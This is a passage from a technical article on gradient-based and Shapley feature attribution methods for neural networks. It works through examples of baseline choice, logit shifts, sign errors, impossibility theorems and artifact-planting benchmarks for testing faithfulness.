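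Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each feature's slope times its difference $x_i - x'_i$. Integrating this rate along the line gives $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating each feature's term separately gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct gap, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. In the saturation example, 20 points give a total of 0.9 and 300 give 0.993, if the slope at the corner counts as zero. The completeness check is more informative here than for KernelSHAP, because nothing forces these scores to add up to the correct gap. A wrong total shows that the program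 used too few points. A correct total is weaker evidence that it used enough, because errors in different features can cancel.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a design flaw in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Atoms with different neighbours got identical scores because the network never fully combined the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

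Integrated Gradients avoids the saturation problem only when the baseline lies outside the flat region. With a baseline of 1.5, the score at $x = 2$ is 0 again, because the output is 1 at both points. Sarpong and Commey point out that in a deep network, slopes can be close to zero along much of the line from the baseline to the input. Those stretches add almost nothing to the scores, so when there are several features, a short steep stretch can determine how the credit is split among them.

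### DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Other methods change the backward pass. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes these differences back through the network, so a large difference counts even if the gradient at the actual input is zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the inputs. Grad-CAM works on image networks with convolutional layers, which produce coarse maps of where patterns occur. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class output over that map, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part. The result covers regions instead of single pixels and does not satisfy completeness. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and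 colleagues, 2025) places Grad-CAM in the same family as gradient times input, and notes that DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and one common form of LRP can all be written with a single modified-gradient formula.

DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples compares

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big).$$

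The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Both sets of scores add up to the output of 1, so checking for completeness doesn't reveal this inconsistency.

### Two complete methods can disagree

Let the model be $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the straight line between the two points, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so the slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (1, 0). To compute Shapley values, we add the features one at a time. The first feature added contributes nothing because the other is still 0, so the second contributes the full increase of 1. Averaging over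 the two possible orders gives (0.5, 0.5).

Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. Integrated Gradients credits the feature that limits the output along the line, while the Shapley value credits both because neither is enough alone. A score of zero for $x_2$ doesn't mean that the feature is dispensable, since setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Integrated Gradients scores can also change abruptly. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to $x_1$, and at (1.01, 1) it all goes to $x_2$, while the Shapley scores stay at one half each.

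The Shapley value averages over all the paths that add features one at a time, which run along the edges of a box between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients instead uses the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this choice by its simplicity and by a version of the symmetry axiom, but they acknowledge that an average over several paths can also satisfy symmetry, as the Shapley value does. The difference between the two methods' scores isn't always so large. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), the Shapley scores are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36.

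### Noisy gradients

Saliency maps of deep networks often look speckled, with high scores for pixels scattered across the image. One possible cause is that slopes can differ sharply between nearly identical images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed an image too slightly for a person to see. The slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, even though the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout. Training pushes a network's outputs towards the right answers but usually does nothing to make its slopes vary smoothly.

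SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the results by eye, on a sample of 200 images. A cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate, and they concede that the speckled maps might accurately describe a network that relies on scattered pixels.

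Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's average gradient is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each input is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that input. Many programs average the absolute values of the gradients instead, and the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model. SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. In the example above, at $x = 2$ with noise of standard deviation 0.2, only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million reaches the sloped part of the function.

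Adding noise can also push pixel values outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) observes this in some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies, estimates the resulting noise at up to 12.6%, and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes fixes that add noise from those that change the backward pass. One of the latter, guided backpropagation, produces sharp images that barely change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

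Integrated Gradients also averages many slopes, but according to *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), integrating along one fixed path can still accumulate noise and produce the same speckled maps. The paper's remedy is sampling, which gives some parts of the path more weight than others. The analyst then has to choose the sampling rule, and different rules give different scores.

### Features that match the baseline

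The factor $x_i - x'_i$ means that Integrated Gradients always gives zero to a feature equal to its baseline value. This is reasonable for the applicant with an average number of late payments, but less so for a picture of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, gradient times input can never highlight the ball, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, and neither can Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Both methods give all the credit to the background. A Shapley value with a single baseline has the same limitation.

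*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows a similar pattern when it applies Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz-63 equations, a simplified three-variable model of convection whose state moves around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables get low scores near the centre of the system, where the inputs are close to the mean.

Expected Gradients addresses this by averaging over many baselines $x'$ from the data:

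$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \alpha \sim U[0, 1].$$

Averaging scores over many baseline images lets a black pixel get credit from comparisons with images that are lighter at that point. This is only a partial fix, because positive and negative comparisons can cancel. In a linear model, they cancel completely when a feature's value equals its average across the baselines, because averaging the scores gives the same result as using the average baseline.

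### Choosing a baseline and a path

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. The baseline needs both properties because a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly, could score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly describe the microscope. For text, they use vectors of zeros in place of the numerical vectors that represent words. Zeros correspond to no real text, but they work tolerably because training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

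The choice of baseline has large effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 images with a standard classifier. It used a measure called DiffID, which is higher when adding the high-scoring pixels raises the classifier's output quickly and removing them lowers it quickly. Integrated Gradients had a DiffID of 0.156 with an image of zeros, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. The paper's own method, which moves from coarse structure to fine detail instead of along a straight line, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. This is evidence that its performance depends less on the baseline, but it doesn't show which baseline is correct, partly because the test must also replace the missing pixels with something and may favour methods that use a similar replacement.

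Averages can be poor baselines even when they seem neutral. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* cautions that a mean state may never occur in reality, especially when there are many variables, so the model may have no training data near it.

The split between features can also depend on the path, although every smooth path between the same two points gives the same total. In the earlier example of the product $x_1x_2$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, because the output stays at zero until $x_2$ begins to rise.

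Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the straight line. Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path based on the gradients along the way, but Sarpong and Commey note that it loses the symmetry property. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) attributes some misleading scores to straight paths that ignore the model's curvature. Its method measures distance by the model's behaviour and takes the shortest path, but it has to approximate that path by sampling, which adds noise. A related method keeps the path close to realistic inputs but needs a separate generative model to determine what is realistic.

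*FRInGe* (2026) observes that the baseline "is not a benign implementation detail", and that earlier fixes average over baselines, construct sets of them or weight the candidates. These methods reduce the influence of any single arbitrary baseline. The analyst still has to choose the distribution, the set or the weights, and no theorem can determine that choice unless the user specifies which comparison they want.

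### Shifting the inputs

Suppose the lender records both incomes as differences from the average of 60 and changes the constant in its formula from 45 to 15 so that every prediction stays the same. The applicant's incomes are now −20 each instead of 40, and the scores from gradient times input change from (−10, −10, +5) to (+5, +5, +5). The incomes seemed to lower the risk before and now seem to raise it. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same two sets of scores, because the baseline used to represent an applicant with no income and now represents one with average incomes.

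Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classify handwritten digits. The second network received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and the constants in its first layer were adjusted to cancel the change. The two networks therefore had identical weights, outputs and plain gradients. But gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros each gave different maps for the two networks. SmoothGrad's maps also differed whenever those of the method it was averaging did.

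Integrated Gradients passed this test when the baseline was a uniform image at the darkest value in the data, because that value shifted with the pixel values. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern, which a uniform baseline can't match. They also constructed a shift from a drawing of a cat, and the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit.

Moving the baseline with the data fixes this problem. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), the scores stay the same if the input and baseline are both shifted or stretched and the model is adjusted to match. Adding the checkered pattern to the baseline too would therefore have left the scores unchanged. The failure came from the rule for choosing the baseline, which ignored the pattern, rather than from the formula.

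Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which cancels the shifts they tried, but they warn that this won't work for every transformation. Analysts also need to know how the data was prepared, and mistakes are harder to spot in audio or text than in images. Some shifts have no simple correction. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) deals with recordings of heartbeats that are not aligned in time. Using a fixed baseline might then mean comparing the peak of one heartbeat with the pause between two others.

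### Shifting the logits

A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit $z_i$ leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that this amount can be any function of the input. Suppose a two-class model has logits $2x_1$ and 0, so $x_2$ has no influence. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes no probability, but it changes the gradient of the first logit from (2, 0) to (2, 10), so $x_2$ now appears five times as important as $x_1$.

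*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) did the same thing to a full-sized image classifier. After the change, heat maps computed from logits kept highlighting the upper left corner, while maps computed from probabilities were the same as before.

Using probabilities, or the difference between two logits, removes this ambiguity, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities. But probabilities bring back saturation. With two classes and a prediction of 99.9%, the probability's slope is only about a thousandth of the logit difference's slope. Srinivas and Fleuret add that noise from training can easily dominate the gradients of a confident prediction when they are this small. They also show that a tiny, rapid ripple in the training loss can change its slopes drastically. For example, a ripple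 0.001 high can have slopes of up to 10 if it repeats often enough.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient and integration methods located the relevant parts of an image better when they used logits, while methods like Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities. Logits remain a standard choice, and Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey defines the output to be explained as a logit when there are several classes.

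Logit gradients often look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by proposing that the logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. To test the idea, they trained versions of an image classifier in which this model matched the data better, then removed the pixels that the gradients ranked as least relevant. The retrained versions' gradients identified irrelevant pixels better than the original network's own gradients, even when the test was run on the original network. Good performance on such a test may therefore come partly from information about images in general and not from the particular network. The retraining also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6% with one technique and to 72.2% with another. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation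 where there is an alternative.

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can greatly amplify one part of the heat map. Because softmax uses only the differences between logits, the sign of a weight also doesn't reliably separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The paper adds a second output branch that uses a sigmoid, a function that converts each logit into a probability separately, so a shift common to all logits does change the probabilities. The heat map comes from this new branch, although the original softmax branch still predicts the class.

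## What do the sign and size of a score say about changing the input?

*Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024) reports that some common assumptions about feature attribution do not hold in general for several of the most popular methods. One is that local attributions identify features whose manipulation would influence the output. Many people make a related assumption when they read a positive score as "raise this feature and the output rises", and a zero as "this feature does not matter". Published descriptions of the methods encourage this reading. For example, *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a medical paper, says a positive attribution means that "the feature generally increases the output of the model".

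A feature can have a positive score even when raising it lowers the prediction, as the lender's linear formula shows. The applicant with incomes of 40 has a score of +5 for verified income, yet each additional thousand dollars of that income lowers the predicted risk by 0.25 points. The score is positive because the weight is negative and the income is below its baseline of 60. A more careful reading is that moving verified income to that baseline would lower the risk by 5 points. This reading is exact for a linear model with a single baseline, but it can fail in models with curves or interactions.

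### A negative score with a positive slope

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study a family of simple polynomials that includes

$$f(x) = x^2 - x.$$

Let the model be $f(x) = x^2 - x$ and the input be $x = 1$, and let the baseline be $+\sqrt{0.6}$ or $-\sqrt{0.6}$ (about ±0.77) with equal chance. The output is 0 at the input and averages 0.6 over the two baselines, because both baselines have a square of 0.6 and their average is zero. With only one feature, completeness means the score must be 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, both for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients averaged over the baselines. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = +1$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output. At $x = 1.1$, the output is 0.11.

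The score is negative because of one of its two baselines. Compared with +0.77, where the output is −0.17, the input gets a score of +0.17. Compared with −0.77, where the output is 1.37, it gets −1.37. The second comparison, with a distant point on the other side of the curve's minimum, outweighs the first, so the average is −0.6.

A score's sign shows whether the method credits the feature's current value with raising the output (positive) or lowering it (negative), compared with the output at the baseline or the average output over several baselines. The sign indicates the effect of changing the feature further only if the model behaves the same way over that change.

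When features interact, the size of a score also may not match the effect of changing the feature. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), both Shapley scores are ½, but raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising $x_2$ doesn't change it.

### A zero for the only feature that can change the output

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small counterexample to this interpretation of a zero score. The model is a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

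| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Starting from (1, 1), changing $x_1$ moves the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing $x_2$ leaves it at 1. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

The calculation treats all four inputs as equally likely, so the average output is 0.75. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, so $x_1$ adds 0.25. If $x_2$ is revealed first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and revealing $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, so $x_1$ adds −0.25. The two contributions of $x_1$ average to 0. $x_2$ adds 0.5 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second, for an average of 0.25. Marginal and conditional removal give the same scores here because the features are independent.

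These scores divide credit correctly, but they fail to answer the question of which feature could change this prediction. Létoffé and colleagues consider this a critical flaw in SHAP and propose a different value function, based on whether fixing a set of features at their present values logically guarantees the prediction. In the tree, fixing $x_1$ guarantees the prediction but fixing $x_2$ does not, so a value function that equals 1 when the guarantee holds and 0 otherwise would give $x_1$ all the credit. Such scores suit the question better, but they no longer show whether a feature pushes the output up or down, or by how much.

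### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a broad class of methods, no cleverer way of reading the scores would avoid these mistakes, which single examples can't establish. They treat reading the scores as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to decide between two claims about the behaviour of a model $f$ near an input, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the output" and "it doesn't". The person sees only the scores $\phi(f)$ and applies a rule $h$, which answers "yes" with probability $h(\phi(f))$. The rule can be arbitrarily complicated.

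Two numbers measure its quality. Let $F_1$ be the models for which "yes" is the right answer and $F_0$ those for which it is wrong. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big].$$

Sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct "yes" over all models in $F_1$, and specificity is the lowest chance of a correct "no" over all models in $F_0$. A person who ignores the scores and says "yes" with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear, where linear means that the scores of a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for such a method, every rule satisfies

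$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal are both complete and linear, so no way of reading their scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline distribution puts some weight outside the region the question is about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model can behave in a chosen way near the input and in an unrelated way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

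The proof uses that freedom. For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions $g_j(x_j)$, these methods give feature $j$ the score

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[g_j(X'_j)\big],$$

where $X'$ is drawn from the baselines. Changing $g_j$ far from the input changes the average on the right but not the behaviour near the input. So we can take one model for which the answer is "yes" and another for which it is "no", and adjust both at a distance until all their scores match. The rule receives the same scores for both and says "yes" with the same probability $p$. Its sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

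Suppose, for example, that two lending models use income as their only feature, and both predict a risk of 30% at an applicant's income of 40 and 20% at the baseline income of 60. As income rises from 40, risk falls immediately in one model but rises at first in the other before falling. Both models give income a score of +10, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether a small pay rise would help or hurt.

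### How often the sign is wrong

Even simple models can have scores with misleading signs. For the family $ax^n - x$, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, when the model is $x^2 - x$ and inputs and baselines are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output is −1/6, so the score is $x^2 - x + 1/6$. This score is negative between about 0.21 and 0.79 and positive elsewhere, while the slope is negative below 0.5 and positive above it. The signs therefore disagree below 0.21 and between 0.5 and 0.79, which is half of the inputs.

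Part of this disagreement arises even for a straight line. For $f(x) = -x$ with the same inputs and baselines, the score is positive for every input below 0.5, although the slope is always −1. Anyone who knows the baseline can correct for this by checking whether the input is above or below it. This correction fails for $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$ with the earlier baselines of ±0.77. The input is above both baselines and the score is negative, so one would infer that the output falls as $x$ rises, but at $x = 1$ it rises.

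Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, using two practical tasks. The first was recourse, or finding a change to the input that would improve a person's outcome. The second was detecting spurious features, or finding out whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold for answering "yes" varies. Random guessing lies on the diagonal, which is also the theorem's bound. They conclude that once the task is defined precisely, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The paper has no table of areas under the curves, so it doesn't summarize the size of that advantage in a single figure.

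### Why the plain gradient passes a local test

The plain gradient isn't complete, and the proof doesn't apply to it. It depends only on the model's behaviour immediately around the input, so changing the model at a distance leaves it unaffected. For a smooth enough function and a small enough step $\delta$,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + f'(x)\,\delta,$$

and the sign of a non-zero slope gives the direction of the change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient succeeds for this reason when the question is strictly local.

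How small the step must be depends on how sharply the function curves. For $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, lowering $x$ by $\delta$ changes the output by $-\delta + \delta^2$. The gradient correctly predicts a fall for any step shorter than 1. A step of exactly 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a longer step raises it. A zero slope is even less informative, as the saturation example showed.

Recourse has a further difficulty, which also affects the gradient. Suppose a model approves applicants whose value of $x$ is at least 1 or at most −1, and nobody can change $x$ by more than 1. An applicant at 0.2 can get approval only by moving up, and an applicant at −0.2 only by moving down. If the sign of a score is meant to show which way to move, the score must be positive at 0.2 and negative at −0.2. A score that varies smoothly must then be zero somewhere between them, where it indicates no direction even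 though a helpful change exists. If the score jumps instead, two nearly identical applicants get opposite advice. An explanation that can list several options, such as "up or down", avoids this problem, but it is no longer one number per feature.

### Asking the model directly

The obvious way to find out what a change to the input would do is to make the change and run the model again. For the applicant with incomes of 40, evaluating the formula twice shows that raising both incomes to 45 lowers the risk from 30% to 27.5%. This method needs no baseline, and it tests the change the applicant has in mind.

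Answering a broader question, such as whether any change within a certain range would alter the output, takes more evaluations because the analyst has to sample many points in that range and compare the results. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse this procedure, and a guarantee for a model with 10 features takes about 20,000 evaluations. Although that is a lot for one question, the KernelSHAP run described earlier needed ten times as many to explain one prediction.

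Direct queries also have limits. The analyst must specify which features change, by how much, and which others change with them. Changing stated income alone produces an application that doesn't match the payslips, and the model's output for it may be as meaningless as the outputs that marginal removal uses. The result also describes only the model's prediction, not the applicant's real chance of repaying.

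### Does a worst case say anything about trained models?

One objection to the theorem is that its sensitivity and specificity are minimums over every model in a class. Two models built to have identical scores are therefore enough to make a rule fail, even if the rule works well on nearly all the models people train. A method that fails for some conceivable model may still be useful, just as a medical test can be useful without being right for every patient.

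The objection has some force, and later work makes it more precise. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions in a class that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. An explanation can therefore rule out some functions and still be uninformative, if the remaining set is as complex as the original.

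By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth, and gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Both become informative for simpler classes of model, such as shallow trees for SHAP and functions with small slopes and curvature for gradients. Another remedy is to give explanations that have been shown to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input, instead of only at one point.

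The result for gradients is consistent with their success on the local test, because the two concern different questions. A slope correctly describes the effect of an infinitely small step, but a differentiable function can bend immediately afterwards. If the curvature is limited, the slope can also be used to bound the effect of a larger step. For example, if the slope is +1 and the second derivative is never larger than 2 in size, a step of 0.1 raises the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. Without such a limit, the slope alone can't bound the effect of a step of 0.1.

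So the answer to the objection depends on what the user knows about the model. Someone who knows that it is a shallow tree or an almost linear function can draw conclusions from the scores that seem impossible under the theorem, because this knowledge excludes the models for which those conclusions would be false. Someone who has only the scores of an unknown network can't exclude those models. For this reason, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust their models are. They doubt that local explanations in their current form would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

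Neither paper's theorems measure how often a typical trained model misleads its users. But the proof relies on how a model behaves on distant inputs, where training constrains it least, as the impossible inputs in marginal removal showed. It is therefore risky to assume without checking that trained models are free of the problem.

### Averages lose the sign or cancel it

Averaging a feature's signed scores over the whole population doesn't reveal the feature's general direction. With conditional removal, this average is exactly zero for every feature of every model, because the population average of $v(S)$ equals the mean prediction whichever features $S$ contains. Revealing another feature therefore changes nothing on average. The same is true of marginal removal when the features are independent. Signed averages can still describe a subgroup. In the loan example, the average score for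 late payments is +5 among applicants with two late payments and −5 among those with none.

Averaging the absolute values of the scores prevents positive and negative scores from canceling out, but it discards their signs. In the loan example, the mean absolute score for late payments would be the same if the formula subtracted 5 points for each late payment instead of adding 5.

Some important features have no overall direction of effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a feature can have the highest mean absolute score but no linear relationship with the model's output. A numerical version of their construction is the model $x_1^2 + x_2$ with independent features. Let $x_1$ be −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and let $x_2$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average of $x_1^2$ is 2, so the score of $x_1$ is +2 at either extreme and −2 in the middle. Its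 mean absolute score is therefore 2, compared with 1 for $x_2$. This makes $x_1$ the most important feature by the usual ranking, but the output rises when $x_1$ moves away from zero in either direction, and the best straight line through its effect is flat.

The surgical paper adds the scores of several features derived from one physiological signal, such as a patient's heart rate over time, because averaging them would break completeness and put the signals on a different scale from single features. If ten features from one signal each score +1, their sum is +10 and their average is +1. Compared with a single feature that scores +2, the signal looks five times as important by its sum and half as important by its average.

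### Shares that don't add up to the gap

Another common step is to divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores for the same prediction:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}.$$

This puts every value between −1 and 1 and makes the absolute values add up to 1. The result is a breakdown of the prediction only if all the scores have the same sign, although it looks like one either way.

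One applicant in the table has stated and verified incomes of 20 and no late payments. The lender's formula predicts a risk of 35% for this applicant, 15 points above the average applicant's 20%. For another applicant, whose incomes are both 50 and who has one late payment, it predicts 25%.

| | Stated income | Verified income | Late payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes of 20, no late payments: score | +10 | +10 | −5 | +15 |
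| Signed share | +40% | +40% | −20% | +60% |
| Absolute share | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Incomes of 50, one late payment: score | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 | +5 |
| Signed share | +50% | +50% | 0% | +100% |

The first applicant's signed shares add up to 60%. The absolute shares add up to 100%, but they are percentages of the sum of the absolute scores, 25 points, rather than of the 15-point prediction gap. A reader who took late payments to explain 20% of the gap would conclude that they added 3 points, when the applicant's clean record has a score of −5 points. Shares also can't be used to compare amounts between applicants. Stated income has a share of 40% for the first applicant and 50% for the second, although its score is four times as large for the first. Publishing the sum of absolute scores next to the shares would let readers recover the original scores.

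Converting scores to percentage shares before averaging them across predictions can also give a different result from converting them afterward. Suppose two features have scores of 9 and 1 for one prediction, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. Converting first gives each feature an average share of 50%, because every prediction gets equal weight, however small its scores are. Averaging the absolute scores first gives shares of about 83% and 17%.

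*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses shares of this kind to compare people with language models. In the experiment, an observer sees how one player divides 30 points with another and can pay to wipe out the divider's earnings. The researchers trained a separate model for each group of observers to predict the decision to punish from the unfairness of the split, the price of punishing and two measures of the observer's reported emotion. They normalised the scores because scores from separately trained models weren't directly comparable. Among humans, the average absolute share was 34.3% for unfairness and 30.7% for the price.

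The four features ranked in the same order for humans and for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but a higher price made humans punish less and GPT-3.5 punish more. Absolute shares don't show this difference because they leave out the direction of each feature's effect. To restore the direction, Liu and colleagues multiplied each feature's average absolute share by the correlation between its values and its scores. For price, the result was −0.286 for humans and +0.142 for GPT-3.5.

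### Reporting direction with its uncertainty

The correlation between a feature and its score can show the direction of the feature's effect only if that direction is consistent. In the model $x_1^2 + x_2$, the correlation between $x_1$ and its score is zero, so the index that Liu and colleagues use would also be zero for $x_1$, even though $x_1$ has the largest mean absolute score. A reader who saw only the index couldn't distinguish $x_1$ from a feature with no effect.

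Kim and colleagues propose a table that keeps importance and direction in separate columns. They select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP scores, put everything on a common scale, and regress the model's predictions on those features. For each feature, the table lists the mean absolute score, the regression coefficient, its standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value.

Fidelity and stability describe the regression as a whole. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the regression reproduces. Stability measures how little the coefficients change when the program resamples the cases and fits the regression again. It is the average of $1/(1+D)$ over the resamples, where $D$ is the relative change in the coefficients, so a change of 25% counts as 0.8 and no change counts as 1.

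For the model $x_1^2 + x_2$, the row for $x_1$ would show the highest importance but a coefficient of zero. The fidelity would be only 0.2, because the regression captures only the part due to $x_2$, which has a variance of 1, while $x_1^2$ has a variance of 4. A reader could tell from these numbers that $x_1$ matters but that no single direction summarises its effect.

The intervals are only for the coefficients of a linear summary of one fixed model, and Kim and colleagues say that the intervals don't account for the earlier selection of features. With a million cases, the interval for $x_1$ would be very narrow and centred on zero, but the fidelity would still be 0.2. A coefficient for the whole population also can't replace a query about one case. A small increase in $x_1$ raises the output at $x_1 = 2$ and lowers it at $x_1 = -2$, but the table has the same row for both.

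## Do the scores find features a model is known to use?

The impossibility theorem does not settle how well attribution methods perform on the models people train in practice. Researchers can test this by building a case where they know which features the model relies on, then checking whether those features get high scores. This is the strongest test of faithfulness because the right answer follows from how they built the case.

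### Planting a feature that the model has to use

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some of the images come from a specialised cancer centre, which adds a small timestamp in the corner, and these images show cancer far more often than the rest. The model may therefore learn to rely on the timestamp. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut or spurious signal because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

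A model trained on cancer images that were deliberately stamped may not use the stamp. Tumours also predict the label, so an accurate model could rely on the tumour, the stamp or both. This makes it hard to test the scores by checking whether they pick out the stamp, because a method that gives the stamp a low score might be right.

Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in earlier tests. One test used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, on the assumption that an accurate model must use the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same pictures, it was accurate whether it was given only the animal, only the background or both. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared scores between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and found some methods more likely than others to credit unimportant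 features. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to this benchmark, which treats a high score as correct for an object that goes with the label, although a model could ignore the object and rely entirely on the background.

Zhou and colleagues' own solution is to scramble the labels first. In a problem with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that uses only the original content of the images then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original content is useless for predicting the new labels. They then add an artifact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. If a model trained on these images reaches 95% accuracy, it must be using the artifact.

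A model can also use the absence of an artifact. If it recognises negative images by a missing watermark, a correct explanation highlights the area where the watermark would be. Earlier tests often counted only the area of an artifact that was present, so a correct explanation could be marked wrong.

### What the planted artifacts showed

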